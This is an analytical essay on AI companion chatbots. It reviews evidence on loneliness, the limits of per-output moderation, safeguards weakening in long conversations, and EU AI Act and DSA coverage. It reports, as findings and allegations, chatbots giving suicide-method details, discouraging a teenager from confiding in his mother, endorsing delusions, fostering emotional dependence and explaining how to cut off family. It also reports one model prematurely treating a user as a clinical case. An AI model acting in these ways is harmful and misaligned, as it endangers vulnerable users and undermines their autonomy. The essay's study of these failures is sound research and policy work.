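The evidence that chatbots relieve loneliness is strongest over short periods. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) describes an experiment comparing 15-minute conversations with three chatbots built on the same model: a caring companion, a general assistant that avoided emotional replies, and a chatbot that could only do sums, unit conversions and grammar. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of this research, reports that talking to a companion reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or using a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. People felt heard, which accounted for much of the relief. The review also cites week-long experiments with similar results, and a six-week study in which the wellbeing of students with a wellness companion improved compared with that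 of students without the app.

Other trials lasting several weeks found no such gain. Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a random human peer better than a highly supportive chatbot*, studied 296 students in their first semester at university. Every day for two weeks, each student texted a chatbot called Sam, texted a randomly chosen fellow student or wrote a short journal entry. The researchers designed Sam to be supportive, using principles from relationship science. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), a summary from the lead author's university, only the students who texted another person became less lonely, and texting Sam worked no better than journaling. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* points out that the human pairs first met briefly in person. That may have helped them. Guingrich and Graziano (2025),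 in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, also found no overall effect on social health among 183 people over 21 days.

These results can be reconciled. The short experiments ask people how they feel just after a conversation, and Kirk and colleagues also found a lift in mood at that point. The lift was about 2.5 points larger with warm versions than with cold ones, but it shrank over the month and did not show up in the health scores. A chatbot can improve a bad evening without making someone less lonely by the end of term. That short-term benefit still matters for a person with nobody to call, and it should count in the chatbot's favour.

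### Why hours of use cannot settle the direction

In the OpenAI and MIT trial, people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever version they used. Phang and colleagues also found that the heaviest users, such as the top tenth, showed more signs of emotional dependence and felt less sociable.

These findings are correlational. One comes from a randomised trial, but the researchers assigned the type of chatbot, not the hours of use. People who were already lonely, or who became lonely during the month, may have talked to the chatbot more for that reason. A third cause, such as losing a job, may have given someone both more free time and fewer people to spend it with.

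Heavier use can correlate with greater loneliness even when the chatbot reduces loneliness. Suppose a lonely man would score 60 on a loneliness scale without a chatbot, and talking to one for an hour a day lowers his score to 57. A less lonely woman would score 40, and talking for ten minutes a day lowers her score to 39.5. The chatbot has helped the man more, but he is still lonelier than the woman. Adjusting for loneliness at the start of the study would account for this difference, but not for someone who becomes lonelier and uses the chatbot more because their partner leaves in the second week.

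Surveys that question the same people repeatedly can at least show what came first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. Greater social use of chatbots predicted greater loneliness later, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. With a broader measure of social connection, they found only the reverse, that people who felt less connected later turned to chatbots more. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. According to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys.

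A similar study looked at the companion product Character.AI. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 adult users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used the product intensively at first tended to use it more for companionship later, even allowing for how much they had done so at the start. To estimate the effect on wellbeing, the researchers multiplied two associations:

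indirect association = a × b

The coefficient a links use in the first survey to use in the second, and b links use in the second survey to wellbeing in the second, after adjusting for earlier use and wellbeing. For intensity of use, a × b was −0.03, so someone who began 1 SD above average in use would have wellbeing about 0.03 SD lower a year later through continued use, which is a very small difference. Spending less time with other people in person accounted for most of the link between later use and lower wellbeing.

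The weak point in Zhang and colleagues' study is that they measured later use, later wellbeing and time with other people in the same survey, so they can't tell which changed first. For example, a user may have turned to Character.AI after falling out with friends. Intensive users were also less likely to return for the second survey. The researchers corrected for the differences they could observe between people who returned and people who didn't, but they don't know how the missing intensive users were doing.

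Causation may run in both directions. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* describes a possible vicious circle, in which people with few friends turn to companions and then see even less of other people. The deactivation trial offers some support for the second step, since time with others rose when researchers took the chatbots away. The people who gained most from stopping were those who had held a ChatGPT account longest. The heaviest daily users did not gain most, as they should have if hours of use were what mattered. Perhaps long habits displace more human contact than long sessions do. But people chose when to open their accounts, so this comparison has the same self-selection problem.

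### What conversation logs add

Logs record what people said to a chatbot, including people who would never join a trial. Phang and colleagues ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations to look for signs such as loneliness, affectionate language and dependence on the model for emotional support. They compared heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode with a random sample of voice mode users. Most people's conversations were neutral or practical, but a small group produced a disproportionate share of the emotional ones, and an average over all users would hide this group almost completely.

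The logs alone don't show that anyone was harmed, since a person may tell a chatbot about a bereavement because it helps. The survey that accompanied the log study found only small differences between heavy users and the random sample, though heavy users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to say that a change in its voice or personality would upset them. People had to volunteer for the survey, so it may have missed the people worst affected.

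In the donated companion chats that Nguyen and colleagues analysed, most of the 114 conversations contained signs of overreliance, but only 9.8% of the users' messages did, so someone checking a random user message would usually find none. The low rate of observable harm in these chats is weak evidence about harm that builds up, because many of the records were short. Among the 63 people whose files had usable dates, half had histories spanning about two and a half hours or less. The records could not show harm that appears after months, or only in the user's life away from the screen.

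Companies have the longer records. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users in a given week show heightened emotional attachment. This is a share of users, not messages, so a person who shows attachment in three of 200 messages that week counts as one whole user but adds very little to a share of messages. The weekly figure also doesn't show whether the same people appear every week, which matters for cumulative harm. They could be a stable group with a lasting attachment, or new people each week, in which case far more people have had a brief one. OpenAI could find out by following accounts over time, as it did when it tracked around 6,000 heavy users of voice mode for three months.

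### Average users and a vulnerable few

The trials suggest that, for ordinary adults, weeks of use can increase reliance on a chatbot and the wish for more AI companionship, and that a flattering chatbot can make other people seem slightly less satisfying. The effects on loneliness and social satisfaction are small, about 0.1 to 0.2 SD, and four weeks of warm conversation did not measurably harm mental health on average.

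An average can hide serious harm to a few users. If one user in a hundred deteriorated by a full SD and nobody else changed, the average would fall by only 0.01 SD. Kirk and colleagues estimated the effect of warm versions on emotional health at zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 SD in either direction, so they could have missed harm of that kind. Rarer problems are even harder to detect. If 0.15% of people are at risk, a trial with 981 participants would include one or two of them.

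Researchers can study vulnerability more directly by recruiting people who are already at risk, but they can't ethically give someone with a developing delusion a chatbot that agrees with it for a month. The flattery trial came closest to testing this, and its participants did not become more certain of their views over the weeks. However, they were discussing jobs and relationships rather than delusions, such as a belief that their neighbours were spying on them.

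The evidence about people at risk comes mostly from correlations, logs and individual cases, including deaths now before the courts. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) cites research suggesting that AI companions can relieve loneliness in isolated people, but that heavy and emotionally dependent use can worsen it, particularly for those with little human support. The people who could benefit most may therefore also be the ones who could be harmed most, and researchers can't yet predict which will happen to a given person. Much less is known about teenagers. Kirk and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues studied only adults, but Zhang and colleagues cite a survey which found that about three-quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion.

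## Does checking each reply miss harm that accumulates?

Researchers in those trials found effects by asking people how they felt and whom they turned to for advice. A filter has only the text, so critics argue that per-output moderation misses harm that builds up.

### The argument step by step

The argument has two premises. One is that some harms depend on the whole series of replies, because small effects add up or because the order matters. The other is that a per-output test covers only the current reply. If both are true, a chatbot can pass the test at every turn and still harm the user.

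In symbols, let x₁, x₂, …, xₙ be the replies that one person receives, and let s(xₜ) be the classifier's score for reply number t, between 0 and 1. With a blocking threshold τ, the whole series gets through if

s(xₜ) < τ for every t

Suppose first that harm is a sum, where h(xₜ) is the amount that reply t adds:

H = h(x₁) + h(x₂) + … + h(xₙ)

Even if the scores track h perfectly, the threshold limits only the size of each term. It doesn't limit the number of terms, so H can keep growing for as long as the person keeps chatting. If the order matters too, harm is a function of the series,

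H = F(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

and F can change when the same replies arrive in a different order, although their individual scores do not.

The trials support the first premise for mild effects, such as growing reliance among people who discussed emotional topics. The evidence for severe harm comes mostly from individual cases.

### Two thousand sympathetic replies

Suppose a woman receives 2,000 sympathetic replies from a companion chatbot over ten weeks, about 29 a day. Each scores 0.05 against a blocking threshold of 0.5, so the filter passes them all. If the score measures how much harm a reply adds, the total is 2,000 × 0.05 = 100. That equals the harm from 200 replies scoring 0.5, all of which the filter would have blocked.

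A real classifier's score is usually the probability that a reply breaks a rule, not a measure of how much harm it does. If the scores in the example are accurate probabilities, about 100 of the 2,000 replies break the rule and the filter misses them all. Those are failures to catch individual bad replies. Harm can also accumulate from replies that break no rule, if each one adds a little to someone's isolation.

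If the company lowered the threshold, nothing would change until it reached 0.05. The filter would then block all 2,000 replies, including those from the first week, when the woman was still seeing her friends. It would also block replies such as "that sounds like an exhausting day" for every other user. If 100 people received replies like these and two became dependent, the filter would end 98 harmless conversations to protect those two.

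Tests on Replika suggest that this problem is real. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) had simulated users talk to the app and labelled its replies. Harm came most often from supportive replies that mirrored what the user had said. Yet only 22.2% of such replies were harmful even after a simulated user disclosed a risk, and 13.8% after one expressed a harmful belief. A filter that blocked all supportive replies in those situations would block between three and six harmless ones for every harmful one. In ordinary conversation, it would presumably block even more harmless replies for each harmful one.

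Adding up the scores doesn't solve the problem either. A limit of 20 on the running total would stop the woman's companion after 400 replies, or two weeks, but it would also stop a contented user's companion after 400 equally warm replies. When every reply scores about the same, the total measures only how much someone uses the product.

### Giving the classifier the history

The example assumes that the classifier sees one reply at a time, but engineers can give it the whole conversation. The score then becomes s(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, u), where u is the user's own messages and whatever else the company knows about the user. This makes the second premise false, and the problem seems to be the classifier's input, not moderation itself.

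An AI judge can rate the same conversation as riskier when it knows more about the user's history. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They had an AI judge score the same health conversations twice, first with only the five preceding turns, then also with a profile of the user drawn from earlier conversations. Among the 5,657 conversations where such a profile existed, about one in four of those first rated low-risk became high-risk. In India, the high-risk share of conversations about emotional wellbeing rose from 40.7% to 61.7%. Only 5.6% to 9.9% of the conversations first rated high-risk became low-risk.

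The study used a language model as the judge and measured risk rather than health outcomes. It also only partly supports the objection, because the profile mostly revealed that advice was dangerous for a particular person, as fasting is for someone with an eating disorder. That danger depends on context but needn't build up over time.

*AI Psychosis* (2026) comes closer to testing accumulation. Its researchers kept a running score of delusional language in the user's messages and adjusted the chatbot's replies to that score, which substantially weakened the escalation. OpenAI's safety summaries apply a similar idea to suicide and violence. In OpenAI's internal tests of difficult cases, the update that introduced them improved safe responses by 50% in long single conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% when the warning signs were spread over several conversations. In everyday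 chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies written with the summaries and those written without them.

The objection therefore shows that moderation can sometimes detect accumulated harm, but detection would only partly help the woman in the example. Suppose a classifier with her full history detects at reply 1,500 that she has stopped seeing her friends. Reply 1,500 is no worse than reply 1, and blocking it won't bring her friends back. The company would have to change how the companion behaves from then on. The classifier might also miss the change, because she might never mention her friends. To limit the loss of privacy, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest profiles that expire, stay on the user's device or remain under the user's control.

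### Replies that were bad on their own

Another objection is that the most serious known cases differ from this example. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that ChatGPT gave him detailed information about methods, advised him not to confide in his mother and offered to help write a suicide note. Each of these replies could be recognised as dangerous without reading the rest of the conversation, and a per-output filter is meant to stop such replies.

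Some relational faults also show up in a single reply. *CAREBench* (2026) tests child safety with individual prompts, and models fail most often in the categories that concern the child's relationship with the AI. In one prompt, a teenager who finds the AI easier to talk to than classmates asks it to become a lasting character called Nyx, and Gemini 3.1 Pro agrees. Overall failure rates ranged from 2.3% for Claude Fable 5 to 58% for GPT-5.4, so companies can greatly reduce such faults without tracking users for weeks.

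Better checks on single replies could prevent serious harm, as this objection says. But the known cases are a skewed sample. Lawyers and journalists can build a case around a shocking reply much more easily than around 2,000 kind ones, so we are less likely to hear about people who were harmed without a shocking reply. What a check catches also depends on its list of forbidden content. According to the complaint, ChatGPT told Adam that his brother knew only the side of him that he chose to show, but that ChatGPT had seen everything and was still his friend. Many readers would find that sinister, but it fits none of the thirteen categories in OpenAI's moderation model.

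The dangerous replies in the complaint also came after months of use. Adam began using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024, and the complaint dates the first discussion of methods to January 2025. If a long history makes a chatbot more likely to produce bad replies, accumulation can help cause even a reply that is plainly harmful on its own.

### How safeguards weaken in long conversations

On 26 August 2025, the day the Raines first filed their suit, OpenAI said that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". It gave the example of a model that correctly suggests a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, gives an answer that breaks its rules.

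The likely mechanism is in-context learning, a language model's tendency to adapt to patterns in the text it is given. The longer a conversation runs in one direction, the more it shapes the next reply, and its influence can outweigh what the model learned in training. The first version of ChatGPT could take in only about 3,000 words at a time, so earlier messages soon dropped out. Some newer models can take in more than a million tokens (words or parts of words), enough for months of chat.

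The Raine complaint cites OpenAI's own tests, in which GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored 100% on avoiding self-harm instructions on single prompts but 73.5% in conversations of several turns. The two tests may have differed in other ways, so length may not explain the whole drop. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* later estimated that an updated model's replies fell short of the company's guidelines 65% to 80% less often. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that OpenAI put the updated GPT-5's reliability in longer, harder conversations at over 95%.

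Outside researchers tested the effect in *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), using transcripts from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. They replayed parts of these conversations to newer models and had another model rate each new reply from 0 to 10 for behaviours such as endorsing a delusion, with a separate cut-off for each behaviour. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time with the ordinary history and 41.1% of the time with 350 earlier messages added.

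The effect varied by behaviour. Each additional 100 messages raised the share of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points and of relational ones, such as declarations of love, by about 6. Flattery and active help with self-harm or violence did not clearly change. Moore and colleagues always continued from the original transcript, not from the new model's reply, so the test measures how a bad history affects the next reply. A better model might have kept the conversation from going that way.

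A long history doesn't make every model less safe. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, gave five models the same conversation with a fictional user who comes to believe that reality is a simulation. They tested each model with none of the conversation, with 50 turns and with all 116. GPT-4o's risk score, on a scale from 0 to 3, rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 with 50 turns and 2.12 with all 116. Grok 4.1 Fast was dangerous even with no history. When the user announced a plan to cut off their family, it explained how to do it. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant became safer as the history grew, and they often used the established rapport to make a warning easier to accept. The researchers collected only one reply for most combinations of model, history and prompt, but the contrast between the two groups of models was large.

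What the user says matters as well as how long the conversation runs. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) compared matched conversations with users in growing distress, with and without delusional beliefs. The same model that intervened when the user was only distressed could treat self-harm as meaningful when the user described it in delusional terms. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that safe responses became less frequent as users kept pursuing a harmful goal.

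These results make per-output moderation more important in long conversations, because a filter outside the model can still catch a bad reply when the model's training no longer prevents it. They also mean a company can't show that a chatbot is safe by testing only its first replies.

### The flagged messages in the Raine case

The Raine complaint alleges that OpenAI's filter flagged 377 messages for self-harm while Adam used ChatGPT, of which 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. It also alleges that flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, but that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation. These are the family's allegations, not a court's findings, and the totals don't separate Adam's messages from ChatGPT's.

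If the figures are right, OpenAI's system mostly detected the danger. With the threshold of 0.5 from the worked example, it would have acted 181 times. But Adam's last photograph, of a noose, allegedly scored 0% for self-harm. OpenAI has said that when its systems fail to block something they should have, the classifier has usually underestimated how severe it was.

The alleged failure to add up the warnings is clearer. A weekly count of flags would have shown at least a sixfold rise in about four months, without any analysis of what the messages meant. The complaint says that OpenAI could analyse whole conversations for patterns like this, but that ChatGPT's instructions were to assume good intentions each time.

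The main allegation is that ChatGPT failed to respond adequately. According to the complaint, it often suggested that Adam seek help but then continued the conversation, even though it could firmly refuse other requests, such as those for copyrighted text. In August 2025, OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy, though it could refer threats to other people.

A model can also recognise a crisis without acting on it. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages from a simulated user who slides towards psychosis. By day 21, GPT-5.1 Instant was consistently treating the conversation as a mental health problem, but it never advised the user to take a break from the conversation. Four other models never recognised the problem.

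The right response to 20 flags a week is harder to determine. The complaint argues that ChatGPT should have ended the discussion and alerted the authorities. But cutting off someone who has confided in nobody else is also risky, and Fraser and colleagues put the number of suicide-related conversations on ChatGPT at more than a million a week. Without knowing how many other users have a record like Adam's, nobody outside OpenAI can say how many people a stricter rule would affect.

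Raine is therefore a better example of a system that allegedly responded to each warning without taking earlier ones into account. It is a poor example of harm from replies that each look harmless.

### Effects that users choose

The last objection is that the accumulated effect may not be harm. A person who talks to a companion every night for ten weeks has decided to do so 70 times. Fraser and colleagues note that users actively work out what these relationships mean and often have human relationships too. If the woman in the example has thought about her evenings and prefers them this way, the company has no obvious right to intervene.

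In the conversations that Nguyen and colleagues studied, no single sign of overreliance reliably went with harm. The significance of each sign depended on factors such as whether the user was distressed or had other support. The same 2,000 replies could harm one person and comfort another, so even a classifier with a complete record of the conversation might not be able to tell which was happening.

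Intervening too early is also a problem. In the test by Sterna and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 began treating the user as a clinical case on day 3 and advised stepping away from the chatbot on 28 of the 30 days. The researchers call this premature. The simulated user later developed psychotic ideas, but many real people who sent the same first messages would not.

Choice is a weaker defence when nobody chose the effect. The woman chose each evening's conversation, but nobody asked her whether she wanted to lose touch with her friends, and she may not know that the companion's replies are making this more likely. The defence is weakest for children and for people who have tried to cut down and failed. For other adults, the argument from choice favours measures that tell them what is happening and let them decide.

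### What is left of the argument

A narrow version of the argument holds despite all three objections. If two people receive the same replies and only one is harmed, a classifier that scores each reply alone cannot distinguish the two cases, however accurate it is and wherever the threshold is set. A classifier that also uses the history might distinguish them, but the company would then need a response other than blocking the latest reply.

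How much this matters depends on how many people are seriously harmed without receiving any reply that a good filter would block, and nobody has counted them. In the worst documented cases, long conversation histories seem to do damage partly by making bad replies more likely, so companies need both better filters and a way to act on repeated warnings. A better filter wouldn't help someone like the woman in the example, because none of the replies she receives are bad. The company would have to change the companion itself, for instance by making it encourage her to see her friends.

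## Manipulation and systemic risk in the EU AI Act and the Digital Services Act

A company may have little reason to redesign a popular companion unless a regulator can require it. Regulators can do that only under a law that covers more than individual replies. The EU has two laws that might qualify, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA). Eom and colleagues see the AI Act as the most developed attempt to regulate platform design and business models as well as content. But they say it fits companions imperfectly, because legislators mainly had in mind systems that perform tasks.

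### The ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans certain manipulative AI systems. A company may not sell, supply or use a system if:

- it uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique;
- the technique materially distorts a person's behaviour, or aims to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken; and
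- this causes significant harm to that person or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

The AI Act's ban on manipulation applies only if there is a plausible causal link between the technique and the behaviour, and between the behaviour and the harm. The ban covers a system and its techniques, so a companion chatbot could violate it even if none of its replies is forbidden. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

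The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (2025), which do not bind the courts, explain each condition. A manipulative technique aims to influence behaviour in a way that undermines free choice. A technique can count as manipulative even if nobody intended it to be, since a model may learn manipulative habits from its training data or because human raters rewarded them. It can also count if the user notices the influence but cannot resist it. This matters for AI companions, because most users know they are talking to software. But a company has a defence if the manipulation is incidental and the company has taken suitable precautions.

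The distortion has to go beyond ordinary persuasion. Authorities normally consider the average member of the affected group, but they can look at a particular person when the manipulation is personalised. They can also act before anyone's behaviour has changed if the system is likely to change it, however long the harm would take to appear. The Commission mentions addiction-like behaviour and gives the example of a well-being chatbot that pushes some users into exercising without rest or water. If the company could reasonably expect this and took no precautions, the system is illegal even though its purpose was to improve people's health.

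Under Recital 29 of the AI Act, part of the preamble that guides how courts read the law, the relevant harms include those that may accumulate over time. The Commission adds that psychological harm may not be immediately apparent, and that authorities should consider cumulative effects, duration and the vulnerability of the people affected. Even brief, reversible effects can become significant if they happen often.

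Two of the Commission's examples are companion apps. One uses human-like features and emotional cues to make users emotionally dependent, which encourages addiction-like behaviour and may lead to suicidal behaviour or harm to others. The Commission presents this as the kind of psychological harm the ban covers. The other is also human-like and keeps users more engaged, but it is not likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment, so the ban does not apply. Because the two apps could have similar features and send similar messages, a company would need to find out what happens to its users to know which one it has built.

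These examples cover suicidal behaviour and harmless engagement, but most relational harm falls between the two. The Commission also says that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because breaking them carries the highest fines. An authority may therefore hesitate to apply Article 5(1)(a) to an AI companion whose users become isolated but are not in danger.

### Children and other vulnerable users

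Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban again requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but an authority does not have to identify a manipulative technique or show that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. The Commission reasons that people in these groups are already less able to protect themselves.

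The guidelines come close to describing relational harm when they discuss children. A system that simulates human emotions can foster unhealthy attachment in children and distort their understanding of real relationships. The resulting harms include anxiety and dependency on the service, both much less extreme than the suicidal behaviour in the adult example. The Commission also recommends a precautionary approach when the risk to vulnerable people is uncertain.

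Lonely adults get less protection because the Commission does not count loneliness as a specific situation, reasoning that anyone can experience it. Extreme poverty does count, and temporary unemployment may. A company that exploits loneliness may still break Article 5(1)(a), but the authority then has to prove that the company used a manipulative technique. Someone with a lasting mental illness might qualify as vulnerable through disability, while someone who has just lost a partner probably would not, although an AI companion may affect both in the same way.

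### Disclosure, risk tiers and the code of practice

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm COBALT, this duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Users must be informed by their first interaction, so the provider of a companion chatbot can comply with a single notice at the start, even if the user stays for years. The notice prevents deception about whether the user is talking to AI, but the Commission accepts that some chatbots may manipulate people despite such notices.

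The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists the Act's four tiers as unacceptable risk, high risk, transparency risk, and minimal or no risk. Article 5 covers the unacceptable tier, and Article 50 covers the transparency tier, where most AI companions belong. The high-risk tier would be more useful against relational harm because its duties include risk management and human oversight for the whole system. But the Act's list of high-risk uses, which covers areas such as employment, education, credit and policing, doesn't include companionship.

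A companion could be classed as high-risk if it uses emotion recognition, which the Act defines as inferring emotions from biometric data, such as a face or voice. A companion that detects sadness in the user's voice could therefore be high-risk, while one that detects it in typed messages would not be, even if it used the information in the same way.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and stricter ones for models with "systemic risk". The Act uses this term for risks that come from the capabilities of the most powerful models and are large enough to affect the EU market, public health or society. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, helps companies comply. Signatories must always assess four risks: harmful manipulation, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

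The code's description of harmful manipulation mentions multi-turn conversations, so a company that tested only single replies would be ignoring part of it. But the description focuses on strategic attempts to change the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions, as in an election campaign. A companion that gradually becomes someone's only friend fits it poorly. Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond the four the code specifies, and a company could include emotional dependence among them, but the code doesn't require it to. The makers of small companion apps built on another company's model usually have no such duties.

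### What changed in 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026. It did not change the two manipulation bans, but it added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The new bans have applied since 2 December, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*.

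The new bans define the harm by what the system produces, so they resemble content rules more than the rest of Article 5 does. A provider breaks them by offering a system intended to generate illegal images, or one that foreseeably and repeatedly generates them without reasonable safeguards, so not every illegal image puts the provider in breach. Legislators suggest safeguards such as refusal training, output controls and filters. Per-output moderation suits this problem well, because anyone who sees the image can recognise the harm.

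The amendments also postponed the duties for high-risk systems on the Act's list to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Until then, even a voice companion that recognises emotions does not have to meet these duties.

### Illegal items and systemic risks

The DSA works on two levels, the first of which concerns illegal content. A user can notify a hosting service of a specific item, such as a threat or a counterfeit product listing, and the service must decide whether to act and give reasons if it removes the item. On online platforms, users can also appeal. Services assess items one at a time under these rules, which are of no use against an AI companion whose messages are all legal.

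The other level is systemic risk, which in the DSA means a risk from a very large service, whatever model runs it. Articles 34 and 35 apply to online platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated because they reach at least 45 million people in the EU each month. The company must assess the risks from the design, functioning and use of its service at least once a year, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. These risks include serious negative consequences for people's physical and mental well-being. Recital 83 mentions interface designs that may stimulate behavioural addictions, and the possible remedies in Article 35 include changing a service's design or features.

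A harm can be systemic under the DSA even if it affects only a small share of users. By OpenAI's figures, 0.15% of ChatGPT's users worldwide show heightened emotional attachment in a given week. If the same share held among the 159.1 million EU users of ChatGPT's search function, it would come to about 240,000 people.

It is less clear which chatbots the DSA covers. Tobias Mast, a researcher quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Stricter EU Rules for ChatGPT* (2026), points out that legislators designed it for services that distribute other people's content, whereas chatbots also create their own. An app in which one company's model talks privately to each user may not be an intermediary. The DSA more plausibly covers Character.AI, because its users publish characters for others to talk to. Articles 34 and 35 also depend on a service's size, so a companion app with a few million users would not be subject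 to them, however strongly it affected those users.

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) reports that fines can reach 6% of global revenue and that the Commission was already investigating Grok, the chatbot on X, under the same law.

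The designation may not cover all of ChatGPT. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the chat function doesn't necessarily search the web, and that the Commission designated Snapchat's social network but not its messaging. If the Commission designated only ChatGPT's search function, OpenAI might only have to assess how that function finds and ranks sources, which has little to do with companionship.

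Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could still be covered, because Article 34 also applies to a service's "related systems". The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026) likewise reports that the designation lets the Commission examine the functions behind ChatGPT and any related system. This seems the better reading, because the same model generates the search answers and the conversation, often in the same chat. A user who asks for a restaurant and then talks about being lonely is still using the same service.

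Classifying ChatGPT as a search engine may also exempt it from the DSA's ban on manipulative interface design and its specific duty to protect minors, which apply to online platforms. OpenAI must still consider minors in its risk assessment, and it must also assess its advertising system. It recently announced that ads would appear in ChatGPT across Europe. Advertising could raise problems under both laws, since one of the Commission's examples of prohibited manipulation is a chatbot whose ads exploit users' emotional dependence.

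The designation also allows approved researchers to request internal ChatGPT data under Article 40 to study systemic risks. They could examine, for example, whether emotional attachment persists in the same accounts from month to month. Researchers without this approval have a right only to publicly accessible data, from which they could learn little about private conversations.

### Six months with a companion

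Suppose a 45-year-old man downloads a companion app in January, shortly after a divorce. The companion is affectionate, remembers what he tells it and messages him every evening. None of its replies breaks a content rule. He sees friends twice a week at first, but by July he has stopped seeing them, sleeps badly and is often anxious.

Under Article 5(1)(a), the case depends first on how the companion behaved. If it was simply warm, the case fails because there is no manipulative technique. The Commission accepts that a company may make a companion human-like and engaging. If the records show that it was warm whenever the user stayed in and cold whenever he went out, an authority could treat this as manipulation, even if the company never planned it.

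The authority would then have to show that the companion distorted the man's behaviour. His isolation consists of dozens of decisions to stay at home, and nobody knows how many he would have made without the companion. Comparing him with the average user would help little, because the average effects in trials were small. The authority could assess him individually because the companion adapted to him, but it would need evidence about his life as well as his chats.

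Six months of isolation, poor sleep and anxiety could count as significant harm. The company would reply that the man's divorce caused the harm. The guidelines support this defence to some extent, because they exclude harm from outside events that a provider could not foresee or control. The company could not have known about his divorce, but anyone who sells companionship can foresee that some customers will be lonely or recently separated. So if the companion did manipulate him, causation would be the hardest part to prove.

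The authority could avoid some of this difficulty by investigating the product and using the man's case only as evidence. It has to show that the system is reasonably likely to cause significant harm, not that it harmed him in particular. If the company had tested two versions of the companion and the users of one had gradually withdrawn from other people, that comparison would be much stronger evidence than his transcript. But the authority would need to know that the test existed, and the company may never have run one.

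The other provisions of the AI Act would help him less. Article 5(1)(b) does not apply because neither loneliness nor a recent divorce is a listed vulnerability. The company satisfied Article 50 when it told him in January that he was talking to an AI.

The DSA's rules on illegal content don't apply because there is no illegal item, and Articles 34 and 35 don't apply because the app is too small. If he had used ChatGPT as his companion from January 2027, OpenAI would have to consider risks to mental well-being, assuming the chat function is covered. The Commission would examine whether OpenAI had properly assessed this kind of risk across its users and responded reasonably, and his isolation alone would not put OpenAI in breach.

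### The text and its enforcement

The DSA's rules on illegal content judge one output at a time, but the bans on manipulation concern a system's techniques and effects, and Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA concern a whole service. The claim that these laws judge single outputs is therefore mostly wrong as a description of the legal text. Eom and colleagues make the narrower criticism that the AI Act fits relational harm imperfectly, and the man's case supports this. Roeingh similarly says that EU law has so far mostly regulated AI companions indirectly. The proposed KIDS Act and the planned Digital Fairness Act could address attachment more directly.

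The claim is more accurate about enforcement, partly because visible harm is easier to act on. *Why Europe Needs Conversational Liability for AI Harms* (Lagodinsky and Vogelezang, 2026) cites an estimate that Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. Researchers could count those images, and six months later legislators adopted a specific ban on systems that generate intimate images without consent. Nobody can count cases of gradual isolation in the same way. Italy's 2023 order against Replika also relied on specific reports about sexual content.

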